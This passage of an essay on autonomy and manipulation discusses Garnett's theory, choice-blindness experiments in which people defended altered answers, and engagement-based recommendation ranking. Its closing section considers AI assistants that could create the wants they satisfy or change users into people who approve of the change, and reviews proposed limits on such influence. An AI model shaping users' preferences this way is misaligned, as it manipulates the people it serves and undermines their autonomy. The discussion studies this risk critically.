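This second condition also requires that her endorsement not result from earlier subjection to someone else's will. The definition therefore uses subjection to explain subjection, but Garnett replies that this makes it recursive rather than circular, because it applies the same test to an earlier case. Suppose the smoker approves of the hypnotist because her brother talked her into trusting hypnotists. We then ask whether she would have endorsed what her brother did and, if so, whether someone had produced that endorsement. People have acted on her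 only a finite number of times, so we eventually reach an influence she wouldn't have endorsed or an attitude that nobody intentionally gave her.

The clause creates another difficulty because Garnett accepts that everyone is to some degree subject to the wills of their parents and teachers. If the smoker's upbringing shaped the values by which she approves of the hypnotist, her approval seems to result from earlier subjection, and so would almost any approval. He could reply that subjection comes in degrees, and that a distant and partial influence shouldn't disqualify her approval. But then the definition needs a limit on how much influence is acceptable, and it has none.

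A person can also be subject to someone else's will without the other person intending it. Garnett imagines a husband who flies into violent rages when he doesn't get what he wants. He hardly thinks about his wife, but she has no reasonable choice except to satisfy his wishes.

### Where resistance comes from

Law protects people by limiting what others can threaten. Garnett compares a slave with a wife in Victorian England whose husband could beat her with little fear of the courts. Even a slave whose master leaves him alone lacks autonomy, because the master could start giving orders at any time.

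Self-worth, which for Garnett means confidence in one's own competence, protects people in a different way. A reasonably confident woman may recheck her reasons when someone disagrees with her, but she keeps her view if they still seem good. If she thought everyone else was a better judge, she would give up her view just because someone disagreed. In the 1944 film *Gaslight*, Gregory makes his wife, Paula, believe that she loses things and forgets what she has done, so that he can hide his crimes from her. She starts out fairly strong but ends up unable to trust herself.

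Critical reflection mainly weakens the control of people who influenced someone long ago, such as the teachers at Enlightened College. Garnett remarks that actually reflecting is what protects a person, and that the capacity to reflect helps only because it makes reflection more likely.

He also suggests in a note that a divided person may be easier to manipulate than a wholehearted one. If so, endorsing a desire without reservation gives it some protection. The smoker's colleague would have a harder time influencing her if she didn't already half suspect that her caution was dull.

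Garnett thinks a person is autonomous if she has enough resistance to manipulation, though people can disagree about how much is enough. Autonomy doesn't require complete resistance or any single source of it.

### A pushover and a stubborn man

On Garnett's theory, a man who abandons his opinion whenever anyone contradicts him lacks autonomy, even if he happens to live among people who have never manipulated him.

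This may sound harsh, since the gardener might love his work and fully endorse that love. But Garnett's theory is about how a person's life goes as a whole, not about which of his desires are his own. The gardener can endorse his desire and still have it only by luck, because the first unscrupulous person he meets could talk him out of it. His friends would make a difference if he could rely on them to step in. Garnett lists the loving support of friends and family among the things that may make people harder to control.

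Some people are sure that they are far better judges than anyone else, and never change their minds however good the reasons. This protects their values well from manipulation. Garnett accepts that such arrogance increases autonomy, though he thinks it is an unattractive way to get it. But it also prevents others from correcting their mistakes, so no one will be able to show an arrogant bully what is wrong with bullying.

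A person who always rejects advice may be less safe from manipulation than he thinks. His wife, for example, can get him to choose Spain for their holiday by praising Italy.

### Defending answers they never gave

Reflection helps people protect their values only if they know what those values are. Experiments on "choice blindness" test whether people notice when someone swaps their choice for a different one. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a magic trick to reverse two of each participant's answers to a moral survey. Most participants (69%) missed at least one reversal, and they often argued coherently for the opposite of what they had originally said.

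*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such reversals have lasting effects. At Lund University in Sweden, 140 participants used a tablet to rate how far they agreed with 12 political statements, for example that the state should take over elementary schools from local authorities. An experimenter then went over four of the answers with each participant. The tablet had secretly moved two of these to the other side of the scale. About half the participants, chosen at random, only had to read out each statement and say their answer, while the rest also had to explain the answer. Everyone could change an answer by pressing a button.

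Participants accepted 52% of the altered answers as their own. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 232 other people, who accepted 50%. In both experiments, participants rated the same statements again a few minutes later and about a week later. The table gives the percentage of new ratings that fell on the opposite side of the scale from the participant's original answer:

| Original answer | Experiment 1, minutes later | Experiment 1, a week later | Experiment 2, minutes later | Experiment 2, a week later |
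|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered, and the participant accepted it | 73% | 41% | 67% | 47% |
| Altered, and the participant corrected it | 10% | 10% | 6% | 8% |
| Not altered | 11% | 12% | 13% | 17% |

The top row overstates the trick's effect, because people were more likely to accept a false answer if they hadn't been confident of the true one. But the tablet chose at random which answers to alter, so we can compare all the altered answers with the unaltered ones. At first the altered ones moved about 12 or 13 points further on a 100-point scale. A week later the difference was roughly 5 points in the first experiment and 7 in the second.

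Strandberg and colleagues also concluded that giving reasons increased the change. Their combined estimates imply that accepted answers moved about 20 points when participants only read them out, and about 30 when they also explained them. A week later the figures were about 10 and 20. This evidence is weaker, because participants who had to explain their answers also corrected more of them, so the two groups may have accepted different kinds of answers. When the researchers included the corrected answers, the difference between the groups could easily have been chance in the first experiment (p = 0.23) and was inconclusive in the second (p = 0.085). Among accepted answers, people who talked longer didn't change more.

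Being involved in politics didn't help people spot the false answers. People did better if they had scored well on a short test of whether they check an obvious but wrong answer before giving it.

Results from other studies are mixed. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) altered Swedish voters' replies during an election campaign. Participants detected no more than 22% of the changes, and how they intended to vote changed. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) used the same method in Argentina and found no change in how people intended to vote. Their participants were also less confident in altered answers than in unaltered ones, even when they hadn't noticed the change. In the United States, *Depolarizing American voters* reports that false feedback made people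 see themselves as more open to competing candidates, "at least momentarily".

Participants stood behind positions they had never taken and answered for them when asked, which is close to what Westlund expects of a self-governing person. An opinion about schools isn't a second-order volition, but something similar could happen to the smoker. Her colleague might say, "You only gave up because your husband made you." If she doesn't remember her own reasons well, she may agree and then find evidence for the claim.

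### Staying open to correction

If the smoker never believed what anyone told her about herself, her colleague's remark would do no harm, but nobody could correct her either. In the earlier example, a man's sister noticed that he first wanted to move to another city the week his rival was promoted. If she had made this up to keep him nearby, he would have heard the same words. Ignoring her would protect him from such a lie, but he would also lose the benefit of what she tells him honestly.

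The castaway is safe from manipulation because she is alone on her island. Garnett agrees that turning one's back on society makes a person more autonomous, but he thinks the loss of love and friendship is far too great. The castaway also has nobody to mention her evening pipe to her. Partial isolation can make people easier to control, as when a jealous husband drives away all his wife's friends and nobody is left to contradict him.

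Having several people to listen to is better than having one, as long as they can judge independently. Suppose the sister is lying, and the man asks three friends whether her story sounds right. If each has a 40% chance of seeing through it, and their chances are independent, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. If they all know only what she has told them, that chance may be no better than 40%. The friends should also want different things, since three people who would all miss him have the same motive to believe her. This is one reason it helps to belong to several groups. But the man still has to decide whom to believe, and if he is like the gardener, he will agree with whoever spoke last.

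Being open about influence helps when the influence depends on going unnoticed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation if told that 90% of patients survive it than if told that 10% die. A doctor can give both figures, though she has to put one first. But openness does little against pressure. Parents may buy a teenager a phone because he nags them for it, even though he hides nothing.

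The participants in Lund could see the false answers on the screen, but they had no record of their original answers that the experimenters didn't control. A smoker who wrote down her reasons for quitting would have such a record and could reread it after talking to her colleague. She might still decide that her old reasons were bad, but she would know that she was changing her mind.

### Recommendation systems

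Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, applies Frankfurt's ideas to the recommendation systems that social media companies use to choose what each person sees. He argues that these systems tend to follow the desires that move people rather than the desires people want to be moved by.

He describes a simplified formula for ranking posts. A post's score is the probability that a user will like it, plus 3 times the probability that she will comment on it and 10 times the probability that she will share it. Suppose she has a 30% chance of liking a cooking video, a 2% chance of commenting and a 1% chance of sharing. The video scores 0.3 + 0.06 + 0.1 = 0.46. For a post that makes her angry, the chances might be 5%, 20% and 10%, so it scores 0.05 + 0.6 + 1 = 1.65. The post that makes her angry will appear above the video, even if she wishes she didn't get drawn into arguments. The full formula also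 adds points for the time she is likely to spend on a post and subtracts points for likely clickbait, but it has no term for her wish to stay out of arguments.

Her behaviour doesn't reveal the wish either. If she pauses on a video for twelve seconds, she may be enjoying it, hating it or talking to her husband. Brown cites an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) in which people could set limits on their phone use that were hard to override. Seventy-eight percent of participants set limits and kept them until the final weeks, and average use fell by 22 minutes a day. This suggests that many people want help resisting their phones, although some may only have wanted more sleep.

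Recommendations can also affect what people endorse. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines. Brown thinks this was a real gain in self-understanding, because House treated the recommendations as a reason to ask herself about her sexuality and didn't just accept them as the answer.

He contrasts her with an imaginary woman, Farah, who considers herself a progressive Muslim. Farah keeps seeing posts aimed at conservative Muslim women, concludes that she must be behaving like one, and starts avoiding her conservative relatives. She actually sees the posts because of where she lives. Like the participants in Lund, she has reasoned from false information about herself, though nobody set out to deceive her.

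Brown wants users to have more control, for example by choosing filters run by outside organisations or telling a system in conversation what they would like to see. Brown also wants better explanations, which should say whether "users like you" means people with similar habits or people who live nearby, a distinction that would have helped Farah. But control has a drawback, since House might never have asked for the series that made her think. Brown suggests a system could point out a pattern in what someone watches and ask if they want more of it. Many users ignore the controls they already have, so these remedies may mostly help people who are already careful.

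It is unclear whether such systems manipulate anyone. On Garnett's theory, changing what someone wants subjects her to a foreign will only if somebody intends the change. A company may intend its users to spend more time on its site without intending to make them quarrelsome. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions several possible responses, including that manipulation doesn't require intent, or that designers who take too little care over how their systems influence people are manipulating them. The answer matters for deciding whom to blame, but it matters less to a woman who has become quarrelsome and stopped minding, because she has lost her earlier wish to be patient whether or not she was manipulated.

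### AI assistants that shape what people want

A personal assistant could have more influence than a list of videos because people may ask it what to do. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, warns that an AI system could become very good at satisfying wants it helps create. A user's satisfaction would then be poor evidence that the system had served her well.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes limits on how such systems may change people. One is that the person should endorse what happened to her, judging by the preferences she has at the end. This condition allows for learning, since people often come to appreciate things they once resisted. But Beth would meet it too, because by the next morning her values led her to approve of what the psychologists did. An assistant could likewise meet it by changing its user into someone who approves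 of the change.

Kanwal and Tran therefore add a limit on influence. They compare a person's expected preferences with those she would have had under some baseline, such as minimal intervention by the system. They cap both the gap at any one time and the sum of the gaps over the whole period. Suppose a woman's desire to see her friends would have stayed at 60 on a 100-point scale, but with the system it falls to 58, 55 and then 50 over three weeks. The gaps are 2, 5 and 10, which sum to 17. A cap of 8 on any single gap would rule this out, even if she were perfectly happy. Kanwal and Tran describe the cap on single gaps as a limit on how fast preferences change, but as written it limits how far they can be from the baseline.

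How well the cap protects someone's values depends partly on the baseline. If a woman's husband has taught her that her wishes don't matter, the cap could stop an assistant from helping her see that they do. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that no intervention is an unsuitable baseline when existing preferences reflect harms such as discrimination or addiction. The cap also measures only how much someone has changed, so a good argument and a sneer count the same if they produce equal change.

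Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that AI systems should represent why people hold their values as well as what they prefer. A system could then distinguish whether a person's values changed because she reconsidered what matters, in a way she would endorse on reflection, or because they drifted under pressure or manipulation. A ranking of her preferences can't show the difference, since both kinds of change may produce the same ranking. Her reasons are better evidence but not conclusive, since the participants in Lund gave reasons too.

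Kanwal and Tran's other conditions include not making a person's factual beliefs less accurate, and keeping her options open when it is unclear what she really wants. If a lonely user asked whether to drop an old friend, an assistant that followed these conditions might ask what had happened and suggest that she talk to someone who knows them both.
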